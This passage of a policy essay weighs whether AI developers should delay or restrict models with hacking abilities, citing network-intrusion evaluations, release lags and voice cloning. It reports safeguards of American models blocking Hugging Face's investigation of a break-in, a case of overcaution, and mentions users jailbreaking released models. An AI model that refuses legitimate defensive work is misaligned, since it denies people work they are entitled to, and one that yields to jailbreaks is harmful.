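The gap between restricted and open-weight models, which justifies strict screening, may be narrowing. Mediafax, citing *WIRED*, describes a November test by the evaluation company Vals in which models broke into two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the goals, and an open-weight model from DeepSeek achieved 73%. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. The restricted model was still clearly ahead on difficult attacks, reaching 27 of 31 goals in the harder network, compared with 21 for DeepSeek's.

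Wrongly blocking work can also do more damage in security than elsewhere. Axios reports that when safeguards kept Hugging Face from using American models to investigate the July break-in, the company used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed out that an American ban on Chinese models would have removed that option too. Under Voice Engine's restriction, a patient who couldn't clone her voice suffered a real loss, but it didn't leave anyone else open to attack.

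The other weakness of screening is that it has to keep working after a model goes on sale, when thousands of users can try to jailbreak it. Withholding the model avoids this problem because people can't jailbreak a model they can't reach. Anthropic itself warned that Fable 5's precautions were not perfect, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

Restricting the function is still usually better than delaying the whole model. Fable 5 is also meant for office work and scientific research, and a delay withholds those uses from everyone because of one ability. A delay also costs the developer money, so it is likely to be short. Anthropic held back its whole model for 63 days, while OpenAI has restricted voice cloning for more than two and a half years and still sells synthetic speech to everyone. A complete delay makes sense while the developer has no working safeguards,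 as was the case for Anthropic in April, but after that it mostly keeps the model from people who never intended to use it for hacking.

### Whether an announcement spurs rivals

When a developer announces a model but withholds it, competitors learn that the ability is possible and may want it too. Gokaslan and colleagues, for example, wrote that they set out to copy the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released it. They would have had no reason to spend $50,000 worth of Google's computing on a replica if OpenAI had published the model in February, and they wouldn't have known what to copy if OpenAI had said nothing about it.

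The evidence that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview led rivals to build similar models is only circumstantial. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 just 16 days later, far too soon to have built it in response. Z.ai is more likely to have been responding. Axios reports that the company deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, adds that Z.ai used AI agents to build such environments and checked that each task was solvable. This takes planning, and Z.ai had four months between Anthropic's announcement and its own. But hacking skill is commercially valuable, and models were already gaining it as they got better at programming, so Z.ai might well have done the same without Anthropic's example.

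GLM-5.3 arrived nearly five months after the announcement, within the four to seven months that AISI had estimated as the lag for open-weight models. If the announcement had strongly spurred Chinese developers, the model should have arrived unusually early. The lag had shortened since 2025, but part of that change came too early for Anthropic's announcement to have caused it. DeepSeek V4, released 17 days after the announcement, was only five months behind on a separate set of AISI tasks.

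Cutting off access may encourage rivals more than announcing a model does. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the American government restricted Fable 5, and argues that such restrictions make open-weight models more attractive. A customer who loses a service overnight has good reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a company doesn't prepare a release in a day.

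Announcements can also encourage restraint. Z.ai first released GLM-5.3 to selected defenders, much as Anthropic had done, and delayed the weights by two weeks. That was hardly enough time to repair anything, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control of the model once the weights were public. But it had published GLM-5.2 without such a delay and now thought that it should have one.

A developer can reduce the risk of spurring rivals by letting defenders use a model before announcing it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which some partners had used for several weeks by 7 April. Those weeks were in addition to the 143 days. Mosk found that the 13 firms' disclosures had nearly doubled in March. A developer can't do this for long, because a secret that dozens of companies share will leak, and outsiders can't check a model they haven't heard of.

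### When to delay

The earlier cases support a delay when outside testers have confirmed the ability, nobody can download a comparable model, and specific defenders are ready to make lasting repairs. Mythos Preview met these conditions in April 2026 for companies like Mozilla, which control their own code and can pay people to fix it. The developer should also estimate beforehand whether the delay will give defenders enough time. If a repair takes up to 90 days and users need another month to install it, a delay of less than four months may be too short even for flaws that defenders find on the first day.

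The earlier cases count against a delay when people can already buy or download the same ability, as they could with voice cloning in 2024. They also count against it when the withheld version is only slightly better than one already released, as with GPT-2 after August 2019, or when the only defence is a detector that the next model will defeat. A delay meant to help volunteers is also of little use if they have no time to write repairs, unless the developer pays for the help they need.

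Once a comparable open-weight model is out, the original reason for the restriction is largely gone. A developer can reasonably reserve for vetted users whatever its model can do beyond the best model anyone can download, but it should stop refusing defenders help that attackers can already get. In late 2026, this would mean giving every verified defender at least as much help as anyone can get by downloading GLM-5.3.
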